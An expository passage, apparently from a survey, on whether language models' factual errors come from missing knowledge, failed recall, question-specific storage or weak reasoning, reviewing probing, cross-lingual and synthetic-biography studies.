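Language models make more mistakes about obscure subjects than about famous ones, and earlier researchers often took this as a sign of limited storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the 20% of pages with the most visits and the 20% with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts.

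The gap in encoding between popular and rare facts is small partly because Gemini 3 Pro already encodes 99.5% of popular facts, which leaves little room to improve. Rare facts are still harder to store, and popularity affects failure rates more for encoding than for recall. The model was 11 times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare fact once encoded (36.7% against 15.4%).

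Failed recall nonetheless accounts for most of the errors on rare facts. Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro lacked five to six, stored but failed to recall about 35, and directly recalled about 60. Even if a developer added every missing fact to its weights, the model would still fail on more than a third of the rare facts unless its recall also improved.

### Facts that show up only inside the model

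Restoring a passage is one way to get at a fact that a model does not produce when asked. In March 2025, Gekhman and colleagues used another way, looking for signs of the right answer in the internal states of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on who married a person, who made a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. These questions have many possible answers, so guessing seldom succeeds.

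They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. A score S then rates each candidate answer. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer b, in which the correct one scores higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of pairs)

K is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The researchers computed K for each of three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. They also computed K for an internal score, which came from a probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If K is higher for the probe than for every external score, the researchers say that the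 model has hidden knowledge.

One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B there were six candidate answers, two of them correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model produced "BMW" with a probability of about 76% and "Volvo" with about 1%, so K was 3/8. When it judged each candidate in turn, K rose to 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above the four wrong ones, so its K was 8/8.

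The probe gave the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also excluded questions where the model had produced a differently worded right answer, the share was 7.2%.

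A probe's ranking might reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training the probe on about 2,000 other questions, so it could not have learned who made the B58. It could still have learned what a likely answer looks like. For example, it may rank a woman's husband first just because his name fits her country and century, even if the model's weights don't store the fact that they married. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many candidates, and the paper's grading totals imply an average of more than 200 per question about spouses. With six candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put both correct answers on top about one time in 15.

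The study provides less evidence about equivalent queries. In principle, K averages over all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment required so many resources that the researchers used only one wording for each. The results show that a model can fail to produce an answer that its internal states favour, but not that another wording would elicit it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that rewording the question may often elicit such an answer, and that some knowledge that seems detectable only from a model's internal states would appear in its answers if the query supplied the right context.

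### How often guessing succeeds

Guessing can inflate a lenient score on open questions too, if the tester allows enough tries. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right on each try, five independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

With 1,000 tries, even a chance of one in a thousand per try gives at least one success 63% of the time. A model that has stored nothing and guesses correctly at that rate would therefore pass the lenient criterion on nearly two facts out of three.

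The results of Gekhman and colleagues show this effect. When the three models chose the most probable token at each step, they answered 21% of the questions correctly on average. For 44% of the questions, at least one of 1,000 sampled answers was right. If all of these correct answers came from stored facts, the probe should have picked out most of them, but choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only to 24%. Even when the right answer was added to every list, the probe's top choice was correct for only 32% of the questions. Although Gekhman and colleagues argue that models know more than their answers reveal, they suggest that the models may have guessed the correct answers that the probe did not choose.

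Calderon and colleagues reduce the risk with their majority rule. A model with a 20% chance per answer would get at least five out of eight right only about 1% of the time. With two encoding tasks, it would pass at least one about 2% of the time. The researchers also tried a pass mark of 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be right, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

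Evasive answers are excluded from grading, so a model that declines seven times and guesses correctly once gets a perfect grade. This should make little difference, because evasive answers were rare. Repeating the question also doesn't reveal whether a consistent answer is a guess. A model that answers "the Boardwalk" whenever someone asks about an early gig in Manchester will give that answer all eight times, and it will be right about Oasis without having stored anything about the band's first show.

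### Answers that the passage gives away

The restored passage creates a similar difficulty, because a model might work out the answer from the surrounding text. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off in the encoding tasks, so that the model could not write out a chain of inference. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject passages whose endings a reader could guess. Its instructions included the example of a passage that says the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg and stops before "South Africa". A reader could complete that passage without knowing anything about Airlink. Three further rounds of checks kept 12,031 of 33,709 possible endings, and the researchers drew the benchmark's facts from these.

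Neither precaution is complete. A model can combine pieces of information while computing its next token, even if it writes nothing down. It also seems possible to infer one of the endings that the instructions present as suitable. The passage describes an ancient stadium in Athens that was refurbished after centuries of neglect and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event. The answer is the first modern Olympics. A model that had stored nothing about the stadium could probably complete the sentence from the fact that Athens hosted those games.

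The small models' low scores show that the passages don't simply give the answers away. Gemma 3 1B passed at least one encoding task on only 14% of the facts. But it is also poor at inference and stores few other facts to reason from, so its score is weak evidence of what GPT-5 might infer. A cleaner control would use passages about events after a model's training ended. The model could not have stored those facts, so its success rate would measure only inference and guessing.

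The main result would hold even if GPT-5 had inferred or guessed a fair number of the facts counted as encoded. Without thinking, GPT-5 does not know roughly 38% of the facts, and nearly 5% of the total are not encoded. For missing facts to explain even half of its failures, GPT-5 would have to have inferred or guessed another 14% of the total, which is more than two-fifths of the facts counted as encoded but not directly recalled. That is possible, but it would mean the filters had largely failed.

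### Why phrasing appeared not to matter

Calderon and colleagues write that "phrasing is not a factor", although they acknowledge a large body of research that finds models sensitive to wording. They compared the questions that stay close to Wikipedia's text with the more natural versions, in four pairs (direct and reverse, each as an open question and as multiple choice). They tested 13 models, each with and without thinking, which gave 4 × 13 × 2 = 104 statistical tests. None showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests.

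These tests compare how many facts a model gets right under each phrasing, without counting how many individual facts change. Suppose a model produced the following results on the 2,150 facts:

| | Right, natural phrasing | Wrong, natural phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Right, phrasing close to Wikipedia | 1,500 | 200 |
| Wrong, phrasing close to Wikipedia | 200 | 250 |

The model gets 1,700 facts right with each phrasing, so the test finds no difference. But it gets 400 facts, nearly 19% of the total, right with one phrasing and wrong with the other. Its strict score is 70% and its lenient score is 88%. Even a test that matched the answers fact by fact would miss these changes if it only compared the number of gains and losses.

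Faghih and colleagues counted changes on individual questions, so they found many changed grades for GPT-4.1 even though its accuracy hardly moved. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

The tests could also have missed modest differences in accuracy. With the correction for 104 tests, a single result, taken alone, would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. If the tests treated the scores for the two phrasings as independent samples, a model with an accuracy of about 80% would have to gain or lose nearly 5 percentage points to reach significance. Most of the changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found were no larger than this.

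Comparing totals is reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was to make sure that one style of question was not generally harder than the other, because this would have distorted their measure of knowledge. But the result does not fit well with their explanation of why recall fails, which is that a query becomes harder the more it differs from the contexts, phrasings and orderings in the training data. If that is right, questions that reuse Wikipedia's wording should have an advantage, but the study finds no significant one. The higher scores on the encoding tasks probably come more from the passage itself, which averages 116 words, than from any match between the wording of the question and the training text.

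If recall depends on wording, the natural phrasing may help with some facts and hurt with others. The 400 changed facts in the example would then be the clearest cases of stored facts that a model recalls when asked one way but not another, and comparing totals cannot reveal them.

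## The view that knowledge depends on the form of the question

The strict view and the view that recall fails both treat the fact about Oasis as a single item that a model either has or lacks. Some researchers doubt that there is any such item. A model might learn to complete a sentence with "the Boardwalk" and, separately, to pick "the Boardwalk" from a list of clubs, with nothing in its weights that serves both abilities. In that case, the question "Does the model know where Oasis first played?" has no answer until someone names the kind of query. The argument has five steps:

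1. If a model stored a fact once and every kind of query drew on that store, a model that could give the fact in answer to one kind of query could also give it in answer to any other kind that it can handle.
2. Models often fail to do this.
3. Researchers who look inside models find different parts supporting the same fact for different kinds of query.
4. So at least some facts have no single store that all queries consult.
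5. So the claim that a model knows a fact is incomplete unless it names a kind of query.

On this view, knowledge is a relation K(m, f, t) between a model m, a fact f, and a kind of query t, such as multiple choice. On the other views, it is a relation between only the model and the fact, K(m, f). A model meets the strict criterion if K(m, f, t) holds for every t in the test, and the lenient criterion if it holds for at least one. Neither criterion settles whether the model "really" knows the fact, because once a tester has recorded the result for each kind of query, there is nothing further to find out.

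### Beliefs that serve only some purposes

Philosophers have developed a similar idea about people, called fragmented belief. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan gives the example of Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know when someone asks her for the name of the youngest von Trapp child. But if someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course, even though both answers depend on the same piece of information.

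Standard theories represent a person's beliefs at a given time with a single object, such as one set of probabilities, and use it to explain all the actions that result from those beliefs. No single probability for "the youngest child was called Gretl" explains both of Lucille's replies. A low probability would not explain her confident "yes", and a high one would not explain why she couldn't produce the name. On a fragmented theory, she can have different information available for different purposes.

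Egan also describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend knew that computers need electricity but did not use that knowledge in deciding what to do. The best-known case comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who reported in 1982 that he had once believed three incompatible things about Princeton: that the railway ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Other philosophers Egan cites on how access to information can vary with the question include Robert Stalnaker and, more recently, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo.

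These cases support a weaker claim than the five-step argument does. Egan finds it natural to say that the name "Gretl" is stored somewhere in Lucille's mind but is not always available. This is close to the view that a model stores a fact and fails to recall it. So one can accept that statements about knowledge should name a purpose and still believe in a single store. Whether a language model has one store or several is a separate, empirical question.

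Lucille might have said "yes" to any plausible name, so before counting her answer as knowledge, a tester should also ask whether the youngest child was called Marta. A model that answers "true" when a statement names the Boardwalk needs the same kind of check.

### Inconsistent beliefs in people and models

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to show that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same moment, because contradictory answers can also come from guessing or from reading a question in two ways. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, a conference paper from 2025, propose three criteria for a true inconsistency:

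- One person gives the inconsistent answers, with no time or opportunity to learn anything new in between.
- The answers plausibly express beliefs and are not guesses.
- The person acknowledges the inconsistency.

In their first experiment, 500 adults each answered a set of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. With the questions in an order like this one, 20.5% gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order, which brings the relevant rule to mind first. Participants could answer "I don't know" to any question, and the researchers did not count a set containing that answer as inconsistent.

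A second experiment, with 274 adults, tested whether people had merely changed their reading of a question. Some sets invited this, for example by asking whether all ducks lay eggs and then whether male ducks do. Among people whose answers conflicted, 8% blamed their own answers on these ambiguous sets, compared with 42% on the ordinary sets. Overall, 8% of participants met all three criteria, which Sommer and Lombrozo consider a very conservative estimate.

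Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments explain the result. If people sort beliefs by topic, all three statements about whales and mammals probably belong to the same fragment, and people should notice the conflict. If every statement is its own fragment, calling it a fragment explains nothing. They prefer a simpler account, in which nobody can check all their beliefs against each other and people correct an inconsistency only when the conflicting beliefs come to mind together.

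A tester can enforce the ban on learning between answers more strictly with a model than with any person, because the model's weights stay fixed and each question can go in a separate conversation. But the two answers may then not come from a single believer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models think for a while, split each conversation into independent branches, and compared the beliefs inferred from each branch. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the models thought, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to a particular conversation rather than to the underlying model.

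Testers can reduce guessing by letting the model decline to answer and by requiring the same answer on repeated runs. Many of the grade changes that Faghih and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 would not count as evidence for this view, because the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

Acknowledgement is the hardest criterion to apply. A tester can show a model its two answers and ask what went wrong, but a model that tends to agree with users may admit a mistake whether or not it made one. The duck questions could serve as a control. If a model admits mistakes as often on ambiguous sets as on ordinary ones, its admissions can't be used as evidence.

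### Whether facts appear on every task at once

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested the idea of a single store by following facts through training. They used OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two 2025 models whose developers have published copies saved at many points in training. They tested 105 copies of the smaller model on 230 facts of five types: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, landmarks' locations, companies' headquarters, and the instruments musicians play. Each fact appeared in six kinds of query, with ten paraphrases of each.

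Suppose the model can already complete "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", and later in training becomes competent at multiple choice. If both tasks read the same store, it should now also be able to pick Paris from a list. Write E(f, t) for the point in training at which the model first reliably gives fact f on task t, E(f, other) for the earliest point at which it gives f on any other task, and E(t) for the point at which it becomes competent at t. A single store then predicts that

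E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

The researchers say a model reliably gives a fact if the first token of the right answer has an average probability above 0.6 across the paraphrases, after adjusting for chance. They count a task as learned once the model reliably gives at least 25% of its facts. They removed pairs of a fact and a task that could not test the prediction, such as those in which the fact first appeared on task t, leaving 1,031 pairs.

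The prediction failed for 47.9% of these pairs, and for 50.3% with the larger model. The results for the smaller model varied by task:

| Task | Pairs tested | Fact appeared by the predicted point |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 148 | 72.3% |
| True or false | 219 | 65.3% |
| Open question | 163 | 49.7% |
| Fill in the blank | 175 | 47.4% |
| Choose the wrong answer | 191 | 41.9% |
| Complete the sentence | 135 | 31.9% |

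Some of these failures are compatible with a single store. When the model has just passed the 25% mark on a task, it may still fail on up to three-quarters of the facts because it is not yet good at the task. A fact that appears one saved copy late also counts as a failure. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the larger model's failure rate to 33.5%, although only about two-thirds as many pairs can then be tested.

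The tasks also differ in difficulty. Picking Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing the name, so a weakly stored fact could appear in multiple choice long before it appears elsewhere. The results show this pattern. When true-or-false questions are excluded as the later task, facts that the model could already select in multiple choice appeared on another task by the predicted point only 3–42% of the time, compared with 40–90% for facts that it could already produce. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that selecting an answer requires less knowledge. Difficulty explains less when the model can already produce the answer. Even when it could give a fact by completing a sentence, the best starting point, the fact failed to appear on other tasks by the predicted point 6–38% of the time.

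A statistical test of the same models' answers avoids the question of timing. If a model's success depended only on how well it had stored a fact and how good it was at a task, the logarithm of its probability for the right answer should be a sum of separate terms:

log p = μ + α(fact) + β(task) + noise

where μ is the overall average. Elhelo and colleagues asked whether the data need a further term, γ(fact, task), for facts that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. They do. In the finished 7B model, this interaction accounts for 23% of the variance, the fact for 35%, the task for 3%, and differences between paraphrases of the same task for 39%.

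The test is stricter than the idea of a single store requires. Suppose one store holds two facts with strengths 0.9 and 0.5, and the probability of a right answer equals the strength on an open question and the square of the strength on a harder task. The probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.81 for the stronger fact and from 0.5 to 0.25 for the weaker one. Because the drops differ, an interaction appears even though both tasks use the same store. Stronger evidence against a single store would be a reversal, where the model did better on Paris than on Rome in one task but worse in another.

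### Different parts of the network for different tasks

Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that support a given fact on a given task. They studied four models from 2024, OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). The parts they considered were neurons, which are small units of computation, and attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. For each pair of fact and task, they used a training procedure to search for a small set of parts that met three conditions.

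**Necessity** means that the model can no longer give the answer when the researchers switch the parts off. **Sufficiency** means that the parts can restore the answer when the question no longer identifies the fact. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with meaningless letters and copied in the parts' activity from the original question. **Specificity** means that neither intervention affects other facts on the same task or the same fact on other tasks. If switching off the parts for "France, open question" stopped the model from answering about Italy, or from picking Paris from a list, the set would not be specific.

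In a representative case, the researchers tested OLMo-2-7B on the official languages of 22 countries. Switching off a set of parts cut accuracy on its own fact and task by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the parts' activity restored 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. The researchers measured all this on paraphrases not used in the search. Results for the other models were similar, and in Gemma-2-27B the cuts in accuracy ranged from 10% to 93%.

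These experiments included only facts on which the model did well in every task. The models therefore answered consistently, or nearly so, about facts for which the researchers found different parts of the network at work in different tasks. If those parts store the fact separately, a model can pass a test of invariance without drawing all its answers from one stored copy. But because the experiments left out facts on which models contradict themselves, they cannot show that separate parts cause contradictions.

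Elhelo and colleagues then let the models think before answering. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts of the model used for the task being tested reduced accuracy by 20–72% without thinking but by only 12–30% with it. Switching off the parts used for whichever other task did the most damage reduced accuracy by at most 8% without thinking but by 11–31% with it. They conclude that thinking draws partly on what the model has stored for other tasks. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question could first write out a sentence that contains the answer.

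This is a plausible explanation of why thinking helps models produce facts they otherwise miss. However, the search required each set to leave only *direct* answers on other tasks unharmed, not answers after thinking. A model that thinks also writes up to 200 tokens with the damaged network, which gives the damage more chances to affect the answer.

### Separate stores or separate routes

Someone who believes in a single store can accept these findings but interpret them differently. A library might have one copy of a book and two catalogues, one by author and one by subject. If someone removes the book's card from the subject catalogue, readers can no longer find the book by subject, but they can still find it by author and can still find every other book by subject. The card is necessary for finding the book by subject and specific to that book, but the book itself is not stored in the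 catalogue.

Elhelo and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that damage to a task's general machinery would impair performance on every fact in that task, and that damage to a shared store would impair performance on the fact in every task. They observed neither, which leaves machinery specific to one fact and one task. In their view, this machinery already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion holds whether it stores the fact or is a route to it.

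The reply shows that a single route serving every fact on a task can't explain what these sets do. It is weaker evidence against the library, a store of facts shared across tasks. The search penalised any set whose removal harmed the same fact on other tasks, so it would have avoided a shared store even if one existed. The sufficiency test doesn't rule one out either, because the researchers copied activity from a run in which the whole network had processed "France", and some of the copied parts may have been passing on an answer from elsewhere. A more direct test would search for small sets whose removal destroys one fact on *all* tasks and leaves other facts intact.

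There is some sign of overlap. When the researchers allowed the sets of neurons for different tasks to overlap, the sets had about 5% of their neurons in common, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. They describe this as a very small shared core.

The difference between storing a fact and being able to retrieve it matters when judging what a model knows. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee show that a model can learn how to retrieve facts separately from the facts themselves. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, on invented countries and capitals. One copy first saw 1,000 facts in five forms, including questions and commands, while the other saw the same facts only as statements. Both then learned 1,000 new facts from statements such as "The capital of X is Y."

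Both copies completed the new statements more than 99% of the time. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a list form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements never produced the capital, while the other produced it for 97.7% of the facts tested. Both had learned the new facts from identical text, so the difference came from their earlier training on other facts. The earlier training helped even when it paired each country with the wrong capital (63.9%) or covered currencies instead of capitals (90.0%).

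Jang and colleagues also made the failing copy succeed without further training. They replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the full statement produces, and accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. The facts must therefore have been in the weights even though that form of request did not retrieve them, which supports the view that a fact is stored but not recalled. The result also suggests that the model can retrieve many facts by one route, whereas Elhelo and colleagues found parts tied to one fact each. Both results may be right, because the requests in the Pythia experiment differ mainly in layout and grammar and all ask for a name, while multiple-choice and true-or-false questions require the model to do something else with the fact.

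Training can reduce this dependence on form. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, from July 2026, compares two ways of teaching new facts to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both from 2025. Models that had only seen a fact's sentence repeated often gave answers that were roughly right but failed exact grading, with a gap of 26–28 percentage points between the paper's lenient and strict grades. When the training included restatements, questions and implications of the fact, the gap shrank to 3–4 points. (These grades concern the quality of single answers, not success across equivalent queries.)

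### The same fact in different languages

If facts are tied to the form in which a model learned them, changing the language of a question should make a large difference to the model's answers. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, Arora, Merugu and colleagues (2025) asked five models 88,334 factual questions in English and five other languages and counted how often the answers contradicted each other. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model and the most consistent of the five, contradicted its English answers about 21% of the time in each of French, Spanish, German and Portuguese, and 43.5% of the time in Hindi. Claude Instant, an older model, dated the founding of Timbuktu to around the 5th century in English, 1087 in French and 1100 in German.

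The questions were machine-translated, so some contradictions may reflect translation errors. But when the questions stayed in English and only the language of the answer changed, Claude 3 Sonnet still contradicted its English answers 17–29% of the time.

Answers may also differ by chance. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, found that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training data. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by sampling 20 answers per fact and language and comparing their whole distributions. The four 2025 models it covers (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick) were still systematically inconsistent.

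Arora and colleagues studied how facts pass between languages by training XGLM-4.5B, an older multilingual model, on invented facts in one language and questioning it in others. Its answers conflicted least between English and German, more between English and Hindi written in Latin letters, and most between English and Hindi in its own script. They infer that consistency between distant languages probably comes from training data that state the same fact in both. A model that answers "the Boardwalk" in English and Hindi may therefore have learned the fact separately in each language.

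Other results suggest that models often have the fact but struggle to retrieve it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tests six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on questions in 17 languages. Some of the questions concern people and things that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. When a model first considered where the fact came from, chose a language to think in and then translated its answer back, accuracy on these questions rose by 15 percentage points over direct answers. Thinking in the language of the question raised it by only 6 points. The paper treats the original errors as failures to retrieve knowledge the models already had, since they received no new information.

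A defender of the form-dependent view can attribute the same gain to the model switching to a different store. Under either explanation, the weights held enough information to answer, but a question in the user's own language did not elicit it. In some cases, the cause may be a failure to match names across languages. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, models hardly ever recall a fact consistently when they fail to match the names of the people or things involved. A model that does not connect "Tombouctou" with "Timbuktu" may hold a single copy of a fact about the city and still fail to recall it in French.

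### Internal states that survive rewording

*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, May 2026), a study of paraphrases, provides evidence for something shared. It examined nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters on 1,400 groups of sentences. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?" and adds rewordings, related questions such as one about France's currency, and unrelated questions such as one about rivers in South America.

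For each group, the researchers looked for directions in the model's internal state that change a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does. If S₁ measures how the state varies with meaning and S₂ how it varies with wording, they chose the directions v with the highest ratio

λ(v) = (vᵀS₁v) / (vᵀS₂v)

They then swapped the part of the state that lies along these directions between sentences. Swapping it between two paraphrases barely changed the model's probabilities for the next word, with a divergence of 0.03–0.05. The divergence was 0.34–0.43 for sentences from the same group with different meanings, and about 0.98 for sentences from different groups.

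The effect between paraphrases is small partly because the researchers selected directions that differ little between paraphrases, although they tested these directions on sentences not used in the selection. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that swapping the rest of the state between paraphrases noticeably changed the output. A stable internal state may also represent a question without containing the answer. A model could represent two sentences as requests for the official language of France and still retrieve the answer from different places.

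Even so, the result fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that the parts they identified for a task also worked on paraphrases left out of the search. Different wordings of the same task therefore seem to share much of their machinery, so separate stores for separate tasks would not explain why GPT-4.1 changes its answer when someone rewords an open question.

The most direct challenge to fragmentation comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested in September 2026 whether one number can predict a model's answers to many kinds of query. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. From some of the answers the researchers inferred a degree of belief z, and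 from z they predicted the rest. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = aⱼ + bⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). Each prompt can have its own threshold and its own amount of noise, through a and b, but all of them must use the same z.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. On these tasks, capable models behave roughly as if one belief guided all their answers, which leaves little for the theory of fragments to explain.

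The prompts included the evidence for each case, so the experiment tested judgement more than recall from the weights. The same method would work for stored facts, with z as the strength of a fact and a separate threshold for each kind of query. Lucille's case could then be explained without fragments, since her memory of "Gretl" could be strong enough for her to recognise the name but too weak for her to produce it. The form-dependent view would gain support if a single strength per fact predicted answers badly because the model gave some facts only in multiple choice and others only in open questions.

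## The view that the model knows the facts but reasons badly

Two queries can depend on the same fact but require different amounts of work. A model can say what year a woman was born by recalling the year, but to say whether she was born in an even year, it also has to work out whether that number is even. If it gets only the first question right, its answers conflict, but the mistake may be in the extra step. On this view, many changed answers come from a failed step between the fact and the answer, so they are not evidence that the model lacks the fact or stores it separately for each kind of question.

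A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model recalls a fact with probability r and carries out each further step correctly with probability s. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a query that needs k further steps gets a right answer with probability

r · sᵏ

With r = 0.90 and s = 0.95, the model is right 90% of the time when k = 0 and 77% of the time when k = 3, although it recalls the fact equally often in both cases. The view therefore predicts that errors will concentrate on versions of a question that need extra steps, and that writing the steps down will help. It is less useful for explaining errors on rewordings that seem to add no steps, such as "live debut" for "first gig".

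### Invented people with known birthdays

This view is hard to test on a model trained on the internet, because nobody knows exactly what its training data contained. If the model correctly answers whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, it may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have contained that question in some form. If it answers wrongly, it may not know his birth year, or it may have been trained on too few such questions to learn what they mean.

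In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided these problems by writing the training data themselves. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. Each biography gave the person's date and city of birth, university, major, employer and employer's city. For the main tests, the training data contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled.

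The researchers then trained the model on questions about some of these people and tested it on 50,000 others. The model had read the biographies of the people in the test but had never seen a question about them, so it could not have memorised the answers. There were four tasks:

- Retrieval asks for an attribute, such as Anya's date of birth.
- Classification asks which group an attribute belongs to, such as whether her birth month is even.
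- Comparison asks how two people's attributes relate, such as who was born later in the year.
- Inverse search gives the attributes and asks for the name.

Retrieval was nearly perfect for most attributes, but it could depend on what the model had to write first. A model might give a full date of birth correctly but fail when asked for the year alone. The biographies gave dates as month, day, year, and the model seemed unable to produce the year without first writing the month and day. When the biographies always named the employer before its city, the model could give the company followed by the city, but usually not the city followed by the company. Inverse search, which means finding a person's name from their attributes, failed almost completely unless the biographies had put some attributes before the name.

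For the classification and comparison tasks, the researchers had the model answer either directly or after writing down the relevant fact, such as "October". They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99, so that the model could not have learned the ranking anywhere else. The table shows the share of correct answers about people in the test group.

| Task | Guessing | Direct, 10,000 people in training | Direct, 50,000 people in training | Fact written first, 50,000 people in training |
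|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Who was born in a later month? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's number modulo 5? | 20.0% | 23.6% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Who has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the majors' numbers? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Missing facts cannot explain these errors, because the model could state nearly 100% of the birth dates and 98% of the majors when asked for them. Extra training in stating the facts made almost no difference when the model had to answer without first writing the fact. Examples with the fact written out also helped little or not at all in that case. Putting filler words before the answer did not help either, which suggests that the model needed the written fact and not just more computation.

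Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot efficiently perform even one operation on a stored fact without writing the fact down. The model could learn to sort the twelve months into even and odd, but it needed 10,000 examples to get three-quarters right and 50,000 to get 95%, when the task should take a few dozen at most. It could also restate a birth month as a number, turning October into 10. The difficulty varied a great deal with the operation, and with luckiness rankings the model barely improved on guessing even after 2.5 million training examples.

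The researchers found similar failures in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It could give the birth dates of the celebrities in the test 99% of the time. When it had to say directly which of two celebrities was older, it was right 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950, and only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. The narrower range is the better test of whether the model used the dates, because a rough idea of when people lived would be enough to separate someone born in 1905 from someone born in 1945. These results don't show how current reasoning models perform.

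### What the score should be if the steps combine

Low accuracy on a two-step question does not by itself show that the steps failed to combine, because each step may fail on its own. Suppose a model recalls 90% of birth years and judges correctly whether a given number is even 98% of the time. If nothing goes wrong between the steps, it answers "Was she born in an even year?" correctly with probability

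0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932

The second term covers the women whose birth year the model does not recall, for whom it guesses right half the time. A score near 93% would therefore mean that the model combines the steps without losing accuracy. A score near 55% would mean that it loses a lot, because guesses account for 5 of those points, and the model would answer correctly for only 50 of the 90 women in every hundred whose years it can recall.

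This failure would greatly lower the score under one of the two criteria for crediting a model with a fact. If the tester asks for both the year and whether it is even, the strict score falls from 88% to 50%, while the lenient score stays at 95%. A reader who saw only the strict score might conclude that the model knows only half of the birth years, although it can state 90% of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li use the same kind of calculation. After training on 10,000 people, with the month written out in half the examples, their model wrote the right birth month 91.0% of the time. If it had always judged the right month correctly and guessed after writing a wrong one, it would have scored 95.5% on whether the month was even. It scored only slightly less, 94.2%, but 80.3% when it had to answer directly. If it recalled the right month equally often in both cases, it judged that month correctly about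 99% of the time after writing it down and 83% of the time when answering directly.

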